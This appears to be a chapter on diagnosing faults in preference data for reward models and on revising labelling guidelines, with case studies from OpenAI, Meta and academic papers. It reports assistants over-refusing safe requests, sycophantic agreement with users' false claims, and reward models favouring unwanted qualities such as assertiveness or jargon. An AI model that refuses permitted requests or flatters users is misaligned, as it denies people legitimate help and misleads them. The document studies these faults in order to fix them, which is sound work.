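OpenAI's internal test set had 588 requests that the assistant should answer and 750 that it should refuse, either outright or gently. The assistant got a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so a team that tested only dangerous requests would not have noticed that it also refused the requests it should have answered.

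The fault was visible in the reward model's scores. On safe requests, it gave refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers. A near tie is enough to do damage because helpful answers vary in quality, while a refusal is short and hard to get wrong. If the scores of helpful answers have a standard deviation of 1 point and a refusal scores 0.1 points below their average, the refusal scores higher than about 46% of them. Refusals also score well on dangerous requests, so an assistant that always refuses loses very little reward.

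Next come the counts. Raters had collected and rated four answers to each prompt. Only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal among the lower-rated answers, and as a result refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. The number of training prompts of each kind roughly accounts for this ratio:

| | Good refusals, on dangerous requests | Bad refusals, on safe requests |
|---|---|---|
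| Original data | 2,679 | About 893 |
| After the repair | 2,679 | 2,679 |

This reconstruction assumes one refusal per prompt. It leaves out soft refusals and refusals that lost marks for style.

A reward model could score answers only by whether they are refusals. If each refusal in the table were compared with one non-refusal, refusals would win 75% of the original comparisons, and the best-fitting model would score them log 3, or about 1.1 points, higher. After the repair, refusals would win half the time and the best-fitting model would give them no lead. Whether an answer is a refusal would then no longer predict the label, so the reward model would have to take the request into account.

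The safety data made up 1% of the reward model's training data. But the other 99% contained no unsafe requests, so this 1% probably held most of the evidence about when to refuse. Ordinary held-out accuracy would have been little help in finding the fault, because on a test set with the same mix, a reward model that got every safety pair wrong would lose only about 1 percentage point.

The fault came from OpenAI's instruction to collect diverse answers. OpenAI hadn't told raters what share of safe prompts should include a refusal. If a user asked how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a running program), a rater could collect one excellent answer, one vague one, one long-winded one and one with a mistake. The set would be diverse and every rating could be correct, but the reward model would learn nothing from it about refusals. Showing the same answers to more raters wouldn't have helped.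 OpenAI later had to explain what it meant by "diverse" and give raters concrete examples.

To repair the data, the researchers wrote about 50 refusals. For every safe prompt, they replaced one of the less-than-ideal answers with one of these refusals. This is much cheaper than collecting new judgements, because the behaviour policy already implies that a refusal should rank below the ideal answer to a safe request.

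The second assistant, which OpenAI compared with the one trained on rules, still refused too many safe requests. It turned down about 16% of those in the internal test, and a smaller assistant trained the same way turned down about 25%. On XSTest, a public set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, the larger one refused 4.5%, compared with 0.5% for an assistant trained only to be helpful.

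The stock refusals may be part of the reason. With 2,679 safe prompts, each refusal on the list would appear about 54 times, so the reward model could learn to score those sentences low instead of needless refusals in general. The categories may also have been unreliable. When an automatic classifier marked a prompt as one to answer, human labels agreed only 85% of the time. Mu and colleagues didn't test either explanation. A developer who copies this repair should keep some refusals off the list and use them only to test the reward model.

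### Qualities that raters reward without being told

Refusals are easy to count because everyone knows what to look for, but a fault is harder to find when raters have been rewarding something the guidelines don't mention, such as a confident tone.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers rate answers by whatever criteria they thought important, while others marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, and much more than factual errors did.

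The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write more assertively or more cautiously, and checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers had more factual errors than normal ones, although the researchers counted fewer.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Good answers may also sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high ratings. But together with the missed errors, it is a good reason to have raters check facts in a separate step before they choose the better answer.

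Agreement with the user is another such quality. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the raters' choices:

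$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they don't differ. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters seem to favour the feature when everything else is equal.

This simple model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. A shift from 50% to 56% is a lead of only 0.24 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, but the assistant can gain it by agreeing in every conversation where the user states an opinion.

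### Finding features that nobody thought to list

Sharma and colleagues could find only the features they had put on their list. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that produces the list from the data:

1. A language model turns each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference with a few features out of a fixed set. They used 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
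2. Another language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers. The researchers test the description on 300 other pairs and discard it if it doesn't match the feature.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

The first two steps don't use the labels, so a developer can run them before paying raters. They show which differences the data can measure. In OpenAI's case, they could have shown that most safe prompts offered no choice between an answer and a refusal.

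Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven public datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the features they found:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
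| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Chatbot Arena is a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and Community Alignment collected choices from people in five countries. When the researchers read the pairs behind the sustainability result, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because three-quarters of that dataset's raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The raters' choices were sensible, but a reward model could still learn to give low scores to answers that discuss sustainability, even when a user asks about it. The remedy is to add pairs where the subject is relevant, without changing the existing labels.

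In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied, and users overwhelmingly voted for the second. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing gets 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Its accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and instruction following, didn't change measurably.

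This is strong evidence that those labels caused much of the reward model's safety problem, because the researchers changed only the labels. But the repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers didn't use it to train an assistant. Swapping labels in favour of refusals also risks the imbalance that OpenAI had to fix, so a developer should test the result on safe requests that look dangerous.

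The regression by itself is weaker evidence, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge, because a feature can predict which answer wins without being the reason raters chose it. Raters also disagree about some features. In Community Alignment, answers in paragraphs did much worse than answers in bullet points, but an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. A developer who finds such a feature needs to decide what the guidelines should require before changing any labels.

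### Changing one quality at a time

A more direct way to test whether a reward model favours a quality is to rewrite an answer to change that quality and little else. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add the quality, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids confusing the quality with other traces of machine rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per quality, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

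The researchers also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer used a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models' preferences about lists mostly matched people's. Their preferences about jargon differed from the majority human preference more than half the time, even though the skew in the training labels was small. Across all five qualities, the average correlation with winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. Counting labels can therefore show where a preference may have started, but not how strong it has become in the reward model.

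To repair the reward models, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted quality and rewrote the losing answer to add it. Much like OpenAI's use of stock refusals, this adds bad examples of a behaviour that had too few. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. Overall results on RewardBench hardly changed.

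The same repair slightly increased disagreement for two qualities, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The reward models had not favoured either quality more often than people did, so the extra examples overcorrected them. Before adding counter-examples, a developer should find out how often careful raters prefer the response with the quality when nothing else differs.

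### Agreement that the user deserves

Counts of sycophancy have a particular problem, because an assistant should agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases by having a language model judge both the user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows how much more often the winning answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

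| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In most datasets, much of the apparent preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. Chatbot Arena was the exception, as its users often rewarded agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships. Community Alignment's raters, by contrast, slightly preferred answers that agreed less. The results seem to depend heavily on who the raters are and what they think they are judging.

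These results weaken the theory that raters simply like being agreed with, but the labels could still be causing the fault. A reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones may learn to favour agreement in general, even if every choice it learned from was reasonable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train reward models on the data to test it. The lesson for developers is to count agreement separately for valid and invalid claims, and to add pairs in which a polite correction is preferred to agreement.

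### When no group of labels stands out

Sometimes the preference data causes a fault that counting does not reveal. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, a model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. They asked the model factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

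The data contained no pairs in which an answer that gave in to the user beat one that did not. Such pairs would have been the obvious explanation for the fault. Only 4% of the data had more than one turn of conversation, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 examples. In those, both answers did as the user asked, and the better-written one won.

The cause seems to have been the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, the developers had marked the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as the winner and the answer from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, as the loser, without having a rater or grader choose between them. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. An assistant trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% for one trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed.

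Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models with different pairs of answer-writers. The log ratio of the two writers' rates of giving in explained about three-quarters of the variation in the results. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect, apparently because each pair carried only a tiny part of the signal.

Reversing the labels is a useful test but a poor fix, because it trains the assistant to imitate the weaker model. Drawing the answers from many models worked better and increased sycophancy less than half as much. This is a strong reason to store the name of the model that wrote each answer, because without it step 3 can't include the one count that would have exposed the problem.

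### Signs that the labels weren't the cause

If the fault appears before preference training, the preference labels can't have caused it. OLMo 3 already gave in 12% of the time before this training, more than a third of its final rate. Developers should therefore run the fixed prompts on a saved version from each stage of training.

A fault can also depend on the text the assistant is given. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph describing the user just before the user's message. This raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini, with no change to the models. The effect nearly disappeared when the paragraph described somebody else. If the fault goes away when the developer removes a user profile or a system prompt, changing that text is a better first step than collecting new labels.

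The reward may also come from a source other than raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for admirable-sounding values, and the one for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model with 20 such rubrics, and with 20 others that favoured the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the second. The effect is small, and the researchers deliberately chose values likely to produce it, but they could not have found it by counting human labels.

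OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Rewriting the rater guidelines would therefore have been the wrong fix.

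When an assistant trains on several reward signals, step 2 requires comparing the scores from each one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company did this after its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI first counted the mentions of goblins by category. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or nearly 80 times as many per response as in all other responses.

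The researchers then compared answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The habit had also spread to ordinary conversations, probably partly because of later training on text that the models had written. A fault can therefore appear in categories where nobody rewarded it.

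The strongest evidence comes from changing only the suspected cause and retraining. If the developer repairs the labels and the fault remains, either the repair was inadequate or the cause lies elsewhere, and the reward scores can help tell which. OpenAI removed the Nerdy reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause, so the company had to instruct its coding assistant to keep the goblins out.

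## Deciding when to revise the scheme

Adding or correcting pairs won't fix a fault if raters are following a rule the developer no longer wants. The developer has to change the rule, even though this can make some existing labels wrong.

### What prompts a revision

Four kinds of event usually lead a developer to reconsider its guidelines:

- An audit or a complaint reveals a gap.
- The behaviour policy changes.
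- Users start to make new kinds of request.
- The people who read the answers change their minds about what makes one good.

The first three are close to the reasons that OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives for updating the Spec, though it lists public complaints and problems found by staff as separate reasons.

A fault in a trained model can be a sign of a gap in the labelling instructions. InstructGPT, for example, hedged on simple questions. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about the limits of the model's knowledge. If so, the instruction needed a qualification, such as "reward doubt only where a well-informed person would also be in doubt".

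The same model tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. In this case the researchers attributed the problem to the training data, which had few prompts containing false premises. Collecting more such prompts would probably have helped more than adding a rule, although the researchers tested neither explanation.

Low agreement is ambiguous because careless raters and unclear guidelines can both cause it. According to Kim and colleagues, when new annotators join midway and their labels don't match the gold set well enough, teams normally retrain them or, preferably, refine the guidelines. Clearer guidelines help everyone who joins later, but a team that already has thousands of labels should first check whether the newcomers missed something the guidelines already cover.

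### Criteria that change as people read answers

People often can't state what they want until they have seen answers that lack it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied this with nine people who used language models in their work. The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a model's output, writes automatic checks for each criterion, and keeps the checks that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Most participants used it to judge how well a model had picked out names from 100 tweets.

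The researchers observed what they call criteria drift: people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes their criteria. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants started by requiring everything the model extracted to be a proper noun, and they marked down any output with an exception. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes returned "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and had to reconsider whether names from hashtags were acceptable.

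Two participants graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and both found this useful. A participant who hadn't done this said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. A pilot should therefore begin with the owners judging some pairs themselves.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people judge outputs. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people, most of whom worked on a task the researchers gave them. The participants had little reason to think about proper nouns beforehand, whereas the owners of a labelling scheme may have spent months on their policy.

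Changing a criterion after seeing outputs also risks lowering the standard to what the model can do. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have done this, or they may have realised that the rule was too strict. Lowering the standard is a particular problem in preference data, because the labels are supposed to move the model towards that standard. Before relaxing a rule, the people who maintain it can ask whether they would still want the change if the model had always followed the old rule.

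One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they thought was fine, to be consistent with their earlier grades. A rater working under prescriptive guidelines should do this, but the label doesn't record their doubt. A checkbox for "I followed the rule, but I think it gives the wrong result here" would record it. The scheme's owners could then count the objections and decide whether to change the rule for everyone, since some raters will otherwise change it for themselves without saying so.

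Labelling criteria may need to change when the model changes, because each new round of data collection can include kinds of answers that the people who wrote the guidelines never saw.

### What a change does to existing labels

Revisions differ greatly in how much existing data they affect:

| Change | Example | Do old labels survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | State that "shorter" means fewer words, not fewer lines | Yes, unless some raters had been counting lines |
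| Adding | Start recording whether an answer flatters the user | Yes, but they have no value for flattery |
| Merging | Combine "rude" and "condescending" into "disrespectful" | Yes, a program can convert them |
| Splitting | Divide "refusal" into "full refusal" and "partial refusal" | Only as the broader category |
| Dropping | Stop asking raters to score coherence | Yes, the other scores still stand |
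| Reordering priorities | Put truthfulness above helpfulness | Yes, unless the two criteria favour different answers |
| Reversing a rule | Let the assistant repeat a slur when translating a user's text, instead of always refusing | No, for pairs that the rule decided |

Developers are most likely to misjudge changes that look like clarifications. In the earlier example, adding "and equally complete" to the rule about short answers reversed most of the labels.

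Similar changes occurred in *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of medical terms in research on prion diseases. At first, its two annotators didn't label the word "brain" as an anatomical location, but under the final guidelines they did. The category already existed, so anyone comparing only the lists of categories would have missed the change. The annotators also moved the names of several types of MRI scan from "imaging test" to "imaging sequence". Most of the changes concerned where a term began and ended or which of two similar labels applied, and the set of categories stayed much the same.

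A developer can test whether a change only clarifies the scheme by labelling a sample of old pairs under both versions. If none of 60 random pairs gets a different winner, the true share of changed labels is probably below 5%. But a random sample may contain none of the pairs the change is meant to address, so the developer should also look for some of those.

Adding an option to an existing question is riskier than adding a separate question, such as one about flattery, because it changes the meaning of the existing answers. For example, a choice between A and B means something different once labellers can also choose a tie.

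Changing which criteria take priority leaves most labels intact. In Buyl and colleagues' study, principles conflicted in no more than about a fifth of pairs, and swapping the order of just two principles would affect fewer. But the reward model learns which criterion takes priority from those pairs, so the new order will not change what it learns unless the developer relabels them.

### InstructGPT's changing instructions

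OpenAI's researchers changed the InstructGPT labelling instructions as they gave raters feedback and came to understand better what they wanted to measure. The most important change was that raters put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

The researchers acknowledged that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. But they had put helpfulness first in training because otherwise they would have had to make difficult decisions about when the model should refuse. Customers' products carried different levels of risk, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

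Labels from the training and evaluation stages look the same in a data file, but a helpful answer with a harmful suggestion could win under the training instructions and lose under the evaluation instructions. Pooling the labels would mean training on opposite priorities. OpenAI avoided this problem by using them for separate purposes, but it therefore tested the model against a standard the model hadn't been trained to meet.

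The results are what one might expect if raters rewarded following the request. On an automatic toxicity score, InstructGPT's text was less toxic than that of its predecessor, GPT-3, when the prompt asked for respectful text. Without that request, InstructGPT was no longer less toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. InstructGPT was also slightly more truthful than GPT-3, even though truthfulness wasn't the top priority in the labelling.

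None of this isolates the effect of the priority order, because OpenAI didn't train an otherwise identical model on labels that put truthfulness first. The researchers called for more study of how different instructions affect the labels and the resulting model.

OpenAI also dropped a category that asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The prompts came from a page where customers tried out the model, so raters had to speculate about how somebody would eventually use the text. Early in the project, OpenAI used this question, but later replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content, denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. Nobody could convert the old labels into the new ones, because a rater might have marked an answer "potentially harmful" for any of these reasons or for another one.

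Changes to a labelling scheme can leave gaps in the data. In OpenAI's published counts, raters marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as "ambiguous". The test prompts lack that field but have one called "intent unclear", also at 7.9%. The field seems to have been renamed, but the matching percentages don't show that raters applied the two labels in the same way. A one-line note in a change log would have settled whether the labels meant the same thing.

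### Google's rule about skipping

A revision can also change which prompts raters judge. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes one such change from December 2024, based on internal guidance that TechCrunch had seen. Before the change, contractors at the outsourcing company GlobalLogic who evaluated Gemini's answers could skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background skipping a specialised question about cardiology.

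The new guidance read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to pass the prompt to someone better qualified.

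Google told Engadget that raters also give feedback on style and format, which doesn't always require expertise. It said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson said the new wording shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters were only judging what they understood.

That is reasonable if the form has separate scores for format and accuracy. If it has only one overall score, a rater who can't judge the medicine may give a high score to a tidy answer that recommends the wrong drug, and nobody can tell from the score which part the rater understood.

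The change could also distort measurements. Suppose a developer has 1,000 specialist prompts. Under the old rule, qualified raters judge 400 of them and are right 85% of the time, and unqualified raters skip the other 600. Under the new rule, unqualified raters judge those 600 and are right 55% of the time. Average accuracy falls from 85% to 67%, although the model and the qualified raters haven't changed. The developer may mistake the change in scores for a change in the model unless it has stored the notes about missing knowledge, which would let it separate the two groups.

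No one has published a comparison of Gemini, or of the ratings, before and after the revision. If Google's description of how it uses the ratings is complete, any harm would have been indirect, for example if misleading scores influenced which version of the model the company released. There is no evidence that this happened.

### Revisions to OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec has a much better public record. With a major update in February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced that the company would regularly publish new versions in an open repository, where anyone can compare the wording. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe several later updates:

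| Update | What OpenAI changed | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Separated the rules that nobody can override from system-level instructions, and ranked them higher | Splitting and reordering |
| September 2025 | Added principles for agents that act on a user's behalf | Adding |
| September 2025 | Replaced the refusal style with "safe completion", meant to make answers near safety limits more helpful and transparent | Partly reversing |
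| October 2025 | Extended the section on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania | Adding |
| December 2025 | Added principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Adding |
| August 2026 | Explained how to handle false or unsupported premises | Clarifying |
| August 2026 | Removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning models | Dropping |

Most of these updates added rules for situations that the earlier text covered poorly or not at all, such as an agent taking an action it can't undo. They probably leave most old preference labels valid, but those labels contain little evidence about the new situations. The change in refusal style, however, may have made old labels wrong where a bare refusal won. OpenAI's earlier scoring rule gave full marks to a short, apologetic refusal. Under the new style, a reply that declines the dangerous part and helps with the rest might well be preferred.

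Dropping a rule can be harmless if the model no longer needs it. The Model Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering a difficult calculation. According to OpenAI, newer models learn to do this in reinforcement learning. Old labels that rewarded showing the work aren't wrong, but there is little reason to collect more.

Somebody has to turn each change to OpenAI's Model Spec into instructions for raters and AI graders, because the spec isn't a set of rater guidelines. OpenAI usually writes the spec to describe behaviour it expects up to three months ahead, and acknowledges that training may lag behind updates. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the date of an update when raters began to apply it, or which labels OpenAI discarded.

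OpenAI tests its models against the spec and reports that newer models comply better. It attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by policies written after their release. Any developer that compares scores across guideline versions has the same problem, and can separate the change in the model from the change in the rules by judging the old and new models' answers under both versions.

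### What happened when a team relabelled ImageNet

Even careful experts may fail to write complete guidelines in advance. Since 2012, researchers have tested image recognition on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs each labelled as one of 1,000 kinds of object. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe relabelling its 50,000 validation images from scratch. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images needed more than one label.

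Some members of the team had already published an analysis of ImageNet's faults, and they assumed they could write reliable guidelines in advance. The team trained seven in-house annotators, who studied each class of object before labelling it and could ask questions in a group chat. Even so, those questions and regular checks kept revealing new problems.

The original instructions told annotators to label every object in an image. Annotators ended up labelling objects only a few dozen pixels wide, which they could recognise only by zooming in and guessing from context, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out on first viewing.

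Annotators also asked whether a toy gun is a gun, and whether a face in a mirror is a face. The team added markers for imitations and reflections, which annotators could apply separately from the object's label. It also revised class names and definitions during labelling.

By the time the guidelines were final, annotators had labelled many images under earlier versions. The team therefore started a second pass to add the new markers and catch remaining mistakes. Volkov and colleagues conclude that nobody can realistically complete annotation on this scale in one pass.

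This case supports Shankar and colleagues' conclusion with people who knew the material far better than their nine participants did. It is only one project, about photographs, so it doesn't prove that complete guidelines are impossible. The 12% error rate also doesn't measure how many errors incomplete guidelines cause, because the original labels came from minimally trained crowdworkers and often reflected the search term that had found the image. Deciding whether a photograph contains a gun is easier than deciding whether an answer is "appropriately warm", so people writing preference guidelines should expect to miss at least as much.

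### The case for freezing the guidelines

Finding a problem is not always enough reason for a developer to change the guidelines, because raters need time to learn a rule and may confuse the old version with the new one. In the study of supportive conversations mentioned earlier, agreement between the two annotators fell after a revision and recovered only in later rounds.

Suppose raters label 1,000 pairs a week and get 8% wrong under the current guidelines. If the guidelines were revised, they would get 12% wrong for the first two weeks, while they learned the changes, and 4% wrong after that.

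| Weeks since the revision | Total errors without it | Total errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 | 240 |
| 4 | 320 | 320 |
| 8 | 640 | 480 |

The revision breaks even after four weeks. If the owners made an equally disruptive change every two weeks, raters would stay at 12% and the labels would be worse than with no revisions, even if each revision improved the scheme. The numbers are invented, and a small clarification would confuse raters much less, but the same reasoning applies to any scheme whose rules change faster than raters can learn them.

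Frequent changes also make faults harder to trace. If the guidelines, the raters and the model all change in the same month, a developer can't easily tell which of them caused a change in the labels. And as the proper-noun example showed, owners who can revise a rule at any time may keep adjusting it to suit the model.

Poor planning causes some of these revisions. In *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a study of labelling for self-driving cars, one practitioner said that teams who skip planning to save time end up redoing the work later. This is consistent with the ImageNet result, because planning that includes a pilot can prevent some revisions but not all.

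A permanent freeze also keeps in place any rule that the owners know is wrong. Raters will apply that rule more and more consistently, so agreement will look excellent even though the labels are wrong. OpenAI says it aims to keep the Model Spec open to revision without turning it into an "unstable moving target".

*Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), which covers the arguments in Chinese court decisions, sensibly allows its owners to add clarifications during the work as long as the existing data stay comparable. For a major change, they record when it takes effect and which cases it covers, and every label can be traced to a version of the guideline.

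Developers already collect preference data in batches, so the scheme's owners can freeze the rules within a batch, collect raters' questions and objections, and release the changes together before the next batch, with examples of what changed. Some problems can't wait, such as a rule that rewards dangerous medical advice. For these, the developer can pause labelling in the affected category while the owners rewrite the rule, and let raters continue with everything else.

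## Handling old labels after a revision

Releasing a revision between batches keeps new labels consistent with one another, but the developer still has the batches that raters labelled under the old scheme. Version tags identify those labels but don't show which are now wrong. If the change was narrow, most are still right.

The developer has six basic options:

| Treatment of old labels | Works best when | Main drawback |
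|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | The change only clarifies a rule | Old and new labels work against each other wherever the rules conflict |
| Discard them | The old answers are out of date too | Many valid labels go to waste |
| Convert them with a program | Categories merge, or a rule reverses | The old loser may be wrong as well |
| Relabel everything | The change affects most pairs | It costs about as much as the original labelling |
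| Relabel only what the change affects | The change is narrow and easy to detect | Some affected pairs escape notice |
| Tell the reward model which guideline applied | Rules change often | The model may ignore the guideline |

### Keeping every label

Developers often keep old data when they add new data. Meta began work on Llama 2 with about 1.5 million open-source pairs and kept them in the mixture throughout, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chat model in commercial use, developers added each new batch to the reward model's training data, and the reward model's accuracy on earlier batches stayed the same or rose slightly. Such retention is normally desirable, but after a revision it means the reward model will probably keep applying the old rule wherever the new labels don't contradict it.

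In the earlier example, raters chose the short answer in 90% of pairs under the old rule and in 10% under the new one. If $s$ is the share of labels that are old, the short answer wins this share of the mixed data:

$$p = 0.9s + 0.1(1-s) = 0.1 + 0.8s$$

The score lead is again the logarithm of the odds:

| Old labels | New labels | Short answer chosen | Its score lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 90% | +2.20 |
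| 60% | 40% | 58% | +0.32 |
| 45% | 55% | 46% | −0.16 |
| 10% | 90% | 18% | −1.52 |
| 0% | 100% | 10% | −2.20 |

When 60% of the labels are old, the reward model still prefers the answer that the new rule rejects. At 45%, it prefers the right answer, but so weakly that the assistant would hardly learn anything from it. Even at 10%, that preference is about a third weaker than it should be. Randomly flipped labels produce the same numbers, but stale labels all fall on the kind of pair the revision was meant to change.

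Adding enough new labels to outweigh the old ones takes a lot of work. If 8,000 old pairs conflict with the new rule, the developer needs 72,000 new pairs of the same kind to bring the old share down to 10%. Relabelling the 8,000 pairs would work better and take a ninth of the effort. The developer could also collect 8,000 new labels and count each one nine times in the loss, but every mistake in them would also count nine times.

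Training a separate reward model on each set of labels doesn't avoid the conflict. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) treats combining reward models as an alternative to combining data when developers train in several rounds, and notes that this requires running all the models in parallel. In this example, averaging leads of +2.20 and −2.20 gives zero, the same result as mixing equal numbers of labels from each set.

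### OpenAI's test with outdated safety labels

There is one published experiment with a reward model that learned from out-of-date labels. Mu and colleagues trained a medium-sized assistant on what they call outdated safety data, and it refused too many safe requests. They then added Rule-Based Rewards to the same reward model without changing its labels. The assistant became safer, and over-refusals fell by 10%, apparently meaning percentage points. Adding the rules to a reward model trained on current labels reduced over-refusals by 16%. (An appendix lists more detailed results, but its column headings don't fit every row, so these figures come from the main text.)

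The experiment doesn't prove that the age of the labels caused the refusals. The researchers don't say which rules had changed since raters made the labels, and the assistant trained on current labels also refused too often. The old data had also supplied example answers for an earlier stage of training, so the reward model may not have been the only source of the problem.

The result shows that a developer can correct much of a reward model's behaviour without relabelling, but the old preference remains in the model. Suppose stale labels give refusals a lead of 1.5 points on safe requests. To put a helpful answer 1 point ahead, the rules have to take 2.5 points off each refusal. Whenever the AI grader fails to recognise a refusal, that deduction isn't applied and the refusal keeps its 1.5-point lead. Rules are a good temporary fix while raters relabel, and perhaps a permanent one if the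 grader is very accurate.

### Discarding old labels

Meta was stricter with the image-understanding version of Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta kept only recent batches of preferences and dropped those whose answers differed too much from what the current model would write, for instance after a change of base model. It did this because the answers were out of date, not because the guidelines had changed. But the two problems often occur together, and there is little point in paying to relabel a batch if its answers are no longer useful.

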